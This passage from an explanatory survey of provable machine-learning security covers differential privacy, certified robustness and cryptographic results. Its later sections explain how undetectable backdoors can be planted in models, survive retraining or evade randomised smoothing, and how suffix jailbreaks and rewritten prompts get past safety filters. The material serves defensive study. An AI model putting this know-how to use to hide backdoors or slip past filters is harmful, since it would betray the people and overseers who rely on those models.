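| 2 | 88.1% | 45.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

These limits hold even if the attacker already knows every other record, because that knowledge only affects the attacker's odds before seeing the output. They also hold for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Any attack is a calculation on the output, and if two datasets produce each output with similar probability, they also produce each result of that calculation with similar probability. If the noise is truly random, the guarantee doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute, so faster computers don't weaken it. In this respect it is more like Shannon's one-time pad than ordinary encryption.

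Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning general facts and applying them to a person. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more, whether or not that smoker took part in the study.

The guarantee weakens predictably with repeated use. When δ is zero, two releases with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of at most 2. Similarly, someone who contributed three records to a dataset has only the weaker protection of an ε three times as large.

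### Clipping and noise

Abadi and colleagues' training method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), builds the guarantee into each small adjustment of the model's parameters:

1. Pick a random group of training examples.
2. For each example separately, calculate the gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error on that example.
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than a fixed limit.
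4. Add the gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
5. Divide by the size of the group and adjust the parameters.

Suppose the limit is 4 and the record of a patient with a very rare disease produces a gradient of length 20. Clipping shrinks it to 4, so this patient can't move the total by more than 4. If the noise added to each parameter's total has a standard deviation of 16, it easily hides this contribution. Averaged over a group of 600, the noise is only about 0.03 per parameter, while the contributions of hundreds of patients who share a pattern add up, so the pattern remains detectable.

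Clipping lets the designers limit how much one record can influence training. Training normally and adding noise to the finished model would be simpler, but nobody knows how far one record can move the parameters over thousands of steps, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

The designers also need to track the total privacy loss. For one run of 10,000 steps, the best earlier theorem gave an ε of 9.34. Abadi and colleagues found a more precise way to add up the losses and got 1.26 for the same run. Leaving δ aside, this lowers the limit on how confident an attacker who starts at even odds can become from 99.99% to 78%, although the model hasn't changed. A large ε can therefore mean that the proof is loose, a problem Koblitz and Menezes also pointed out in cryptography.

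The method satisfies Kerckhoffs' principle. Abadi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training method, has the model's parameters, and may even control all the other training data. Only the noise and the random selection of examples for each group have to stay secret, and both are generated anew at every step.

Differential privacy reduced accuracy. On handwritten digits, a model without protection scored 98.3%, while private models scored 97% at an ε of 8, 95% at 2 and 90% at 0.5. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from about 80% to 73% at an ε of 8 and 67% at 2.

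### Teachers that answer only when they agree

PATE, in which teacher models trained on separate records vote on each answer, protects privacy without changing how any model learns. But every answer weakens the privacy guarantee, so the teachers can answer only a limited number of queries. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, the original 2016 paper, explains that the teachers may also have memorised details of their records. The operator therefore keeps the teachers private and has them label a fixed number of public examples. A student model learns from those labels, and anyone can then use it without limit.

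*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) added a test of agreement among the teachers. The system answers only if the leading label's votes, plus some noise, reach a threshold, such as 200 out of 250. The test needs its own noise because one person's record could affect whether the teachers agree. If the votes pass the test, the system adds a smaller amount of noise to each label's count and returns the label with the highest noisy count.

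With a standard deviation of 40 for that smaller noise, a vote of 240 to 10 produces the wrong winner about once in 40,000 times. A vote of 126 to 124 does so 49% of the time, so the student would learn little from the answer, and its privacy cost would be much higher. The table compares the new version with the original:

| Task | Original PATE | With the agreement test | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
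| Handwritten digits | 98.0% (ε = 2.04) | 98.5% (ε = 1.97) | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 90.7% (ε = 8.19) | 91.6% (ε = 4.96) | 92.8% |
| Census records | 83.0% (ε = 2.66) | 83.7% (ε = 1.90) | 85.0% |
| 150 printed symbols | 72.4% (ε = 4.3) | 75.5% (ε = 2.03) | 82.2% |

Both privacy and accuracy improved on every task compared with the older version of PATE. Papernot told the National Academies workshop that this ran counter to the conventional wisdom that privacy always reduces usefulness, but models without privacy were still 0.7 to 6.7 percentage points more accurate. Some of the improvement came from a different kind of noise, not from demanding agreement.

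These values of ε are low because the teachers happened to agree on this particular data, so, unusually, the values themselves could reveal something about the records. Papernot and colleagues describe how to publish a noisy version instead, which increases the privacy loss by less than 50%.

### Private language models

NIST describes differential privacy as relatively mature and lists large technology companies and the US Census Bureau among its users. Google has used it to fine-tune models with billions of parameters on thousands of machines, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the company's software library for private training.

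Pretraining, which comes before fine-tuning, uses most of a language model's training data. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, called it the largest open model of its kind. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion, and applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), roughly 750 English words.

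The noise in each step is the same however many examples the step uses, so large groups drown it out. VaultGemma's training used about 518,000 sequences per step, for 100,000 steps, on 2,048 chips. The technical report, also called *VaultGemma* (2025), compares its scores with those of Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size with a newer design and no privacy guarantee, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

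| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google estimates that its privately trained model performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Its researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it would produce the next 50. It did not reproduce any of them, even allowing for small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some passages.

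VaultGemma does worst on trivia. This fits the definition of differential privacy, which requires a model to behave almost as if it had never seen a fact that appears in only one sequence. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models tend to make things up rather than say less. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, then checked each claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it was older than all the articles.

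Differential privacy reduced performance less in fine-tuning. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new articles about AI, the supported share rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without privacy and to 33.8% with an ε of 16. With an ε of 8 it fell to 31.6%, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful about those topics.

In another experiment, GPT-2 trained at an ε of 13 or less learned none of the invented facts in its training set, even those it saw 900 times. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the training set contained only 30 different facts, too little data to outweigh the noise. But the result still limits Papernot's argument that privacy and learning have the same aim. That argument holds for patterns that many records share, but the two aims conflict when a fact appears in only a few.

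### What people still dispute

At an ε of 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to become almost certain whether a record was in the training data, yet models trained with this ε often resist real attacks. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) suggests that this is because the definition covers an attacker who knows every other record, while real attackers usually know only what kind of data the developers used, so a weaker guarantee is enough against them. This is reasonable, but it again relies on an assumption about what attackers know, and k-anonymity failed because it relied on such an assumption. NIST says there is no simple answer to how large ε can be and leaves the choice to each user.

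VaultGemma's guarantee treats each copy of a document as separate, and Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Leaving δ aside, someone whose text appears seven times is protected only at an ε of 14, which is practically no protection. The same applies to someone who wrote seven different posts, or whose address is on seven websites. Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect all of a user's data together where developers know which data belongs to whom. Developers usually don't know this for data from the open web.

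**Public data.** Developers often pretrain a model on web text without differential privacy, then apply it when fine-tuning on, say, medical notes. The guarantee then covers only the notes, and the VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security". If a note was also on the web, the model may already have memorised it. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning on articles newer than the model's pretraining data. It is also harder to assume that public text is harmless now that an agent can identify people from their forum posts for a few dollars.

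A privacy proof applies only to code that meets its assumptions. Abadi and colleagues' proof assumes that each example has an independent chance of joining each group, but they say programmers usually shuffle the data and divide it up, because that is faster. VaultGemma's developers also began with a simpler method, then switched to random sampling to get the best guarantee. Krawczyk's proof about SSL had a similar gap, because it left out padding. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, warn of such pitfalls in turning the mathematics into software, and *JAX-Privacy* adds that ordinary training libraries make errors hard to avoid and to spot.

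Researchers look for these errors with privacy audits. They train models with and without a particular record, then count how often an attack correctly detects the record and how often it raises a false alarm. If δ is zero, the detection rate can be at most e^ε times the false alarm rate. An attack that detects the record in 60% of the models trained with it, and raises a false alarm in 1% of the models trained without it, therefore shows that ε is at least ln 60, or about 4.1. If the developers claimed an ε of 2, and the audit included enough models to rule out chance, their code or their proof is wrong. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues used an audit to show that a published training program did not provide the privacy its designers claimed.

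Training so many models takes a lot of compute. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* gets a useful estimate from fewer models, and *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) combines evidence from several attacks. But an audit can only show that ε is at least a certain size, since a better attack might reveal more, so setting an upper limit requires a proof.

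### Could security have a definition like this?

All these disputes are about how to apply the definition. Nobody has broken the definition itself, as researchers broke k-anonymity. They also broke InstaHide, which never defined privacy. Much of the definition's strength comes from comparing two runs of the same algorithm, so nobody has to decide which facts are sensitive or which answers are correct. The encryption game has the same advantage. Papernot also points out that differential privacy is a property of the algorithm, not the data, and wonders whether a definition of security could be the same, since some datasets are harder than others to learn robustly. The definition also limits leaks instead of forbidding them, and designers can enforce that limit by clipping.

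Differential privacy limits the effect of data poisoning, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds records. With an ε of 1 and a δ of zero, one added record can raise the chance of a bad outcome from 1% to at most 2.7%. With five added records, the limit is 148 times the original chance, which is no limit here because it exceeds 100%, and in practice attackers can often add thousands of records.

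Differential privacy's approach is harder to apply to altered inputs and prompt injection. A model can work well when each of its million training records has almost no effect on it, but its answer has to depend on the input that a user asks it to judge. Designers can set a weaker requirement, that small changes to the input never change the answer. They then have to define a small change, which is difficult for text because adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning.

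## Can resistance to altered inputs be proved?

Adversarial training leaves open whether a better attack exists, and only a proof can settle that. A classifier *f* has certified robustness at an input *x*, with radius *r*, if someone has proved that

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*

The bars stand for the distance between two inputs, which researchers usually measure in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value, so an attacker may alter every value in a picture as long as each change is small. The ℓ₂ distance is the ordinary one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ₂ distance of 1 lets an attacker change one value from 0 to 1, or change all 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture by about two-thirds of one step on a 255-step colour scale.

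The definition requires only that the answer stays the same, so even a wrong answer can have a certificate. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a proof that the answer stays the same within the radius. *LiST* (2026) explains that certified accuracy can underestimate a model's true robustness, because a proof may fail even when no attack exists, while accuracy when tested under attack can overestimate it, because the attack may miss a change that would fool the model.

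### Bounding every neuron

One way to find a proof is to calculate the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a parameter, and in many networks replaces a negative total with zero. For example, a picture might have only two pixels, with brightness 0.6 and 0.4. Neuron A adds them, neuron B subtracts the second from the first, and the network's score is A minus B. A positive score means "stop sign". A is 1.0 and B is 0.2, so the score is 0.8.

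Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1:

1. The first pixel is then between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. A is between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. B is between 0 and 0.4.
4. The score is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and at most 1.2.

The score is always positive, so a few sums have covered every picture the attacker could make.

If the attacker can change each pixel by 0.25, A is between 0.5 and 1.5, B is between 0 and 0.7, and the lower bound on the score is −0.2. The proof therefore fails, even though the score can't actually fall below 0.3. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest A, which needs a dark first pixel, with the highest B, which needs a bright one. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

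The proof succeeds if the problem is split by the first pixel's value. One calculation covers values from 0.35 to 0.6 and another covers 0.6 to 0.85, and the lower bound is 0.05 in both. A verification program can also record how each neuron depends on the pixels, instead of only its lowest and highest values. The leading program, α,β-CROWN, combines both ideas. It often splits on whether a neuron's total is positive or negative, which can require a lot of computation, since 30 totals of unknown sign allow more than a billion combinations.

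Another method limits how fast the score can change. In the two-pixel network, the score changes by at most twice the distance between two pictures, so a score of 0.8 gives a certified distance of 0.4. For a deep network, the simplest limit is the product of the limits for its layers, and ten layers that can each double a distance give a useless factor of 1,024. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building networks from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs.

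### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing doesn't look inside the network at all. The system makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues first derived a guarantee for this kind of method from differential privacy, which also uses noise to limit the effect of a small change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the exact radius:

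*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is the probability of the most common answer and *p*_B is that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If σ is 0.5, *p*_A is 0.99 and *p*_B is 0.01, the two positions are 2.33 and −2.33, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

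The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures largely overlap. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance of 0.5, which is one standard deviation of the noise, the top answer's probability can fall from 99% to no lower than 91%. The limit is 63% at a distance of 1 and 50% at 1.16, where the runner-up could tie with the top answer. These limits hold for any network, so knowing every parameter doesn't help an attacker within the radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

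In practice, the operator has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which uses 100,000 copies and accepts a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. With 10,000 copies, of which 9,900 agree, accepting the same chance of error reduces the radius in the example from 1.16 to about 1.11. Even if all 10,000 agree, the radius is only about 1.6, and it rises to only 1.9 if all of 100,000 copies agree.

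Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so recent systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Because this can introduce new errors, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues trained their classifier on the denoised pictures it classified worst (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025).

### How much people can prove

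The table compares proofs with tests. The test figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which examined 186 defended models published up to 2024, using results from a standard set of four attacks. The proofs that bound every neuron come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The other proofs are among the strongest results published in 2025 and 2026.

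| Images and limit | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | Tested only | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | Bounds on every neuron | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per value | Bounds on every neuron | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 0.14 | Layers that don't stretch distances | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 0.42 | Layers that don't stretch distances | 92.7% | 55.8% |
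| CIFAR-10, distance 1 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | Tested only | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, distance 0.14 | Layers that don't stretch distances | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, distance 1 | Layers that don't stretch distances | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, distance 1 | Smoothing | 79% | 64% |

Only rows with the same images and the same limit are directly comparable. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best tested model scores more than twice as high as the best model with proofs, but a better attack could lower its 75.3% score.

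Smoothing does far better than the other method on ImageNet, although its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Hedayatnia and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet images, so the true figure could be from about 55% to 73%. But smoothing has clearly improved since Cohen and colleagues' original version, which had a certified accuracy of 22% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 1, less than half the current figure.

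The 2026 competition tested verification programs on networks that other people supplied. In each of the main track's 3,373 problems, a program had a limited time to prove that a network had a given property or find an input that violated it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Vibecheck, a new program, came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

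The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 VGG-16 properties, though some of them let an attacker change only a single pixel. Hu and colleagues certify networks of up to two billion parameters, but they designed those networks to be certified. Smoothing has no fixed size limit, since it requires only the network's outputs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies it to a 305-million-parameter classifier that receives its inputs from a 552-million-parameter diffusion model.

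A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. Two image classifiers in the competition were transformers, the type of network behind language models, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The winning program proved only 123 of their 200 properties. Another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, and nobody found a violation, but ACT also gave wrong results on other problems. No program produced a proof for any of the 45 problems about recognising traffic signs, and the winner found violations in 36 of them.

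### What a proof costs

One main drawback is lower accuracy. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right. The best tested model gets 93.6% right, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Some of this gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel matched each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this limit was 7.6 percentage points.

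Whether the loss is worth it depends on how common attacks are. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, the best tested model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of all images. For the model with proofs at the same limit, the threshold is 54%, counting only its guaranteed answers. An operator might still choose the model with proofs if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, but few services are in that position.

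The other main drawback is the amount of computation needed. A smoothed classifier that uses 10,000 noisy copies needs 10,000 times as much computation to certify an answer as an ordinary classifier needs to give one. Fenaux and colleagues say this often makes provable defences impractical. Bounding every neuron can also take a long time. The competition included problems from six networks trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had previously spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 properties of these networks, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them.

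Those failures make it hard to tell which network is more robust. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and a wider version had 60.3%. But the program ran out of time on 6.6% of the images for the first network and 14.3% for the wider one. True robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 72.6% for the first and 74.6% for the second, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

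The programs that produce the proofs also contain mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from fourth-placed NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such result from the winner. Rounding is a particular difficulty because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. The competition's organisers want every program to eventually output a proof that other software can check. People would then have to trust only the checker, a smaller trusted computing base.

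### Attackers who ignore the limit

The most serious objection is that real attackers have no reason to stay within the radius. Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and three colleagues argued this in 2018 in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for realistic situations in which an attacker would have to make a change too small to notice, and found little evidence that these were common. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down. A spammer can write a new message, and anyone can keep trying ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. This last attack is easy against the model with proofs at 8/255, which misclassifies 43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

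The stickers on Bo Li's stop sign, which a human driver would still recognise, show how large the gap is. If the stickers covered 2% of an ImageNet-sized picture and changed each colour value there by half its range, the distance would be about 27. The largest radius Hedayatnia and colleagues report for ImageNet is 3, where their certified accuracy is 29%. The change to each value would be about 32 times the 4/255 limit used in tests.

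Researchers can instead choose limits that describe physical changes. In one set of competition problems, entrants check whether a robot's classifier gives the same answer when its camera moves slightly, and the winner proved 93 of 100 properties. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, and a robot's camera moves much more than that whenever the robot moves.

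Larger radii alone would not solve this. Shifting a detailed picture by one pixel can substantially change thousands of values without changing what the picture shows, while a change that is much smaller in measured distance could turn a 3 into an 8 on a blurred number plate. Designers would need a distance measure that matches what people consider the same picture, and nobody has an exact one.

### Certificates for text

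Distance is even harder to define for text. In one set of competition problems, researchers rewrote a sentence in many ways, converted each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verification program had to show that a small classifier gave the same answer everywhere in the box. The sentences included questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice. The winning program solved all 1,080 problems. It proved that the answer stayed the same in 418 and found violations in the other 662.

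A proof of this kind covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence. But a new way of asking the same question may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proofs also covered only the classifiers, which had just 4,000 or so parameters, and not the much larger language model that produced the numbers they worked on.

Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids measuring meaning by assuming a limit on how many tokens an attacker can add. Some jailbreaks get a harmful request past a safety filter by adding a string of apparent nonsense. If the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end, the system checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request as harmful, the system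 is certain to reject the prompt, whatever the attacker added.

The proof is simple and works for any filter. But it depends on the filter detecting the harmful request in the first place, as Majumdar and Chavan (2026) note in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. If the filter misses 5% of plainly worded harmful requests, erase-and-check gives no guarantee for those. It also gives none against an attacker who rewrites the request, presents it as dialogue for a novel, or adds 21 tokens. Nasr and colleagues' search attacks rewrote whole prompts, so the guarantee would not have covered them.

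Without these restrictions, the number of checks grows quickly. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, a system that allows for three inserted tokens in a 100-token prompt has to check 166,751 versions. Allowing for 20 would take more than 10²⁰ checks. Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless request. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes are independent, checking 21 versions of each request raises the share of harmless requests it blocks from 1% to 19%. The real increase would probably be smaller because the versions are similar.

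Even within the token limit, the certificate relies on the filter to classify which requests are harmful, just as Villa and colleagues left the test of an acceptable answer to others.

### When the limit comes from the task

Supporters of certification can reply that a narrow guarantee still ends the arms race within its limits. Athalye and colleagues broke defences that hid the gradient by using a cleverer search, but no search can find a change that a correct proof has ruled out. Certificates also partly answer a 2018 complaint by Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot that verification tools couldn't cover inputs the defender had not yet seen. A smoothed classifier can calculate a radius for each new picture as it arrives, although this radius doesn't show that the classifier's answer is right.

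The reply is weaker for image classifiers than it sounds. Even within a distance of 1, smoothing certified correct answers for only 64 of the 100 ImageNet pictures, so attackers can keep working on the rest. They can also exceed the limit with little or no extra effort, as with the stickers. The encryption game covers every message, so attackers have no easier kind to switch to. A proof about small pixel changes mostly leads attackers to try other changes, and is useful only where something else prevents those.

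For some tasks, engineers can state rules that cover whole ranges of inputs, so they don't need examples of typical inputs or a definition of a small change. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can specify, for example, what the advice must be when the other aircraft is far away. In 2017 some of the 186 standard checks of such rules took days or never finished. In 2026 three programs completed all of them, with a time limit of about two minutes per check. They proved that the rule held in 139 checks and found violations in the other 47, which gives engineers specific faults to fix.

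Other controllers in the competition had to satisfy their safety rules everywhere in a bounded range of conditions. The winner settled all 12 of these problems, proving that the rules held in six and finding violations in the other six. Proofs like these come closest to what Papernot wanted, because they cover every input the controller should receive, whether it comes from an accident or an attacker.

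These proofs still depend on a correct description of the world. One set of problems about keeping a drone stable used a small neural network to approximate how the drone moves. The winner solved all 80 problems, but its 68 proofs are about that approximation, and a real drone may behave differently in a gust of wind. An attacker can also interfere with the sensors, so that the controller responds correctly to false readings. Seshia and colleagues' rule about keeping a minimum distance had the same weakness.

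Certification is therefore most useful for small networks with few inputs, where physics sets the limits and engineers can write down the rules. In those cases it can give a definite answer instead of a search for attacks. For large image classifiers it gives a sound guarantee against one kind of attack, but real attackers can usually use another. Zhang adds that methods which work for small models often don't scale cleanly to larger or more realistic ones, and language models are far larger than any transformer in the competition.

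## What do cryptographic proofs rule out?

When a verification program fails to prove that a network is robust, a better program might still succeed. For some problems, however, cryptographers have proved that no practical program can succeed unless a widely trusted hardness assumption is false. The proofs use reductions, as security proofs for ciphers do, but here the assumed hardness often helps the attacker.

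### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Suppose a bank pays another company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on records the company has never seen. But the company may have planted a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, such as adding a few cents to the amount requested, guarantees approval. The company could then sell these changes to applicants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that the bank may have no way to detect the backdoor.

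In this definition, a dishonest trainer produces a classifier and a secret backdoor key. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no feasible computation can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. This is much like the encryption game, except that the attacker keeps the secret and the defender has to guess.

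The result depends on what the bank can see:

| | The bank can only query the model | The bank can read the whole model and its training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods covered | All | Two simple methods, for networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard or, for the other method, finding a hidden cluster in a random network is |
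| Can someone who sees backdoored inputs make new ones? | No | Yes, after seeing just one |

The lattice problems concern general lattices, not the structured ones that Anthropic's algorithm of November 2026 exploits. If these problems are hard, an assumption that much of post-quantum encryption also relies on, the backdoors would stay hidden.

Even if the bank chooses the training program and the data, and the company proves that it used them, the company can still hide a backdoor of the kind in the last column by tampering only with the random numbers that training uses. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply those numbers itself or generate them jointly with the company. Such proofs also take much more work than the training does, and they don't help a bank that doesn't know which program to run and is paying for the company's expertise.

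Training the model a little more may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change under further training by gradient descent. They left open whether a backdoor can survive further training if it is also undetectable to someone who inspects the model.

The theorem also limits certification. Suppose an ideal training method always produces robust classifiers, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A sound verification program must reject the backdoored classifier, since a tiny change to any input can change the classifier's answer. But the program can't distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one, so it must reject nearly all the honestly trained ones too. Any certificate a program does find is still valid. If α,β-CROWN proves that no change within a certain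 radius alters an answer, then no backdoor can alter it within that radius either. But for some training methods, verification programs can't find such proofs even when the model is robust.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses an idea from the 1980s to treat suspicious models the way people treat their hands. People wash their hands without checking for germs, because washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

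Imagine a program that adds and subtracts numbers and keeps the last two digits. It gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, including 37 + 45. Instead of asking that question, the user picks a random number, say 71, and asks for 37 + 71, which gives 08, and 45 − 71, which gives 74. The user then asks for 08 + 74 and gets 82, the right answer. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. By repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result, the user can make an error very unlikely without learning which questions the program gets wrong.

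The same approach works on a model if the true answers depend almost linearly on the inputs. Suppose a model estimates house prices, and its trainer may have corrupted the estimate for one particular house. The defender picks two random points on a line through that house, one twice as far away as the other in the same direction, and runs the model on both. If the model's output is $260,000 at the nearer point and $300,000 at the farther one, the line gives $220,000 for the house. The defender repeats this with new random points and takes the median result. This works even if the trainer has corrupted the estimates for every similar house, because the random points are nearly always elsewhere. If the model were wrong in many places, an ordinary accuracy test would reveal it.

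This method needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features in each input. But it magnifies small errors. In the basic version, if each house has 100 features and the defender wants to be within $1,000, the model must usually be within 50 cents.

The defender doesn't have to trust the model, but does have to assume that the true answers roughly follow a certain kind of rule. Goldwasser and colleagues have methods for answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of rules that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a rule of this kind for recognising a stop sign. When the defender does know that the answers are nearly linear, fitting a new model is often easy anyway. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

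Their definition of security may be more widely useful than their methods. It requires the cleaned model to be essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. They compare this guarantee with differential privacy. Papernot had wondered whether security could have such a definition, and this one covers every backdoor that leaves the model accurate on average.

Randomised smoothing doesn't protect against a dishonest trainer in this way. It queries the model only near the input being certified, and the trainer can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood. The certificate would then be valid even though the answer was wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested smoothing as a partial remedy in 2022, but it works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. A trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design the backdoor to need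 a larger change.

### Which models a defender can protect

A defender may not need to clean the whole model if they can recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses the kind of inputs the model will receive and an original model from some class, such as decision trees of a certain size.
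2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second model from the same class, which gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on almost all other inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the model. The trigger has to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could hide a backdoor too easily.

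One defence is to retrain. Suppose the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million. The defender collects 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspicious model's own answers, and trains a new model on them. The chance that any of those labels comes from the backdoor is at most 20%. If none does, the new model learns only the original behaviour and will probably give the original answer to the input being checked. The defender trains several such models and rejects the input if most of them disagree with the suspicious model's answer to it.

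This works only if 200,000 examples are enough to learn from. The number needed depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if the share of altered answers is far smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

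A defender with realistic computing power can still protect any class that is efficient to learn. But no feasible defence covers the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can carry out any efficient calculation. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programmers can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no single method can protect every network. The theorem does not settle whether a method could protect the networks that ordinary training produces.

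Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a billion reaches a given answer 30 questions deep. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, its altered answer has to be at a depth like this, so the defender can reject any input that goes too deep.

### An attack or a defence for every task

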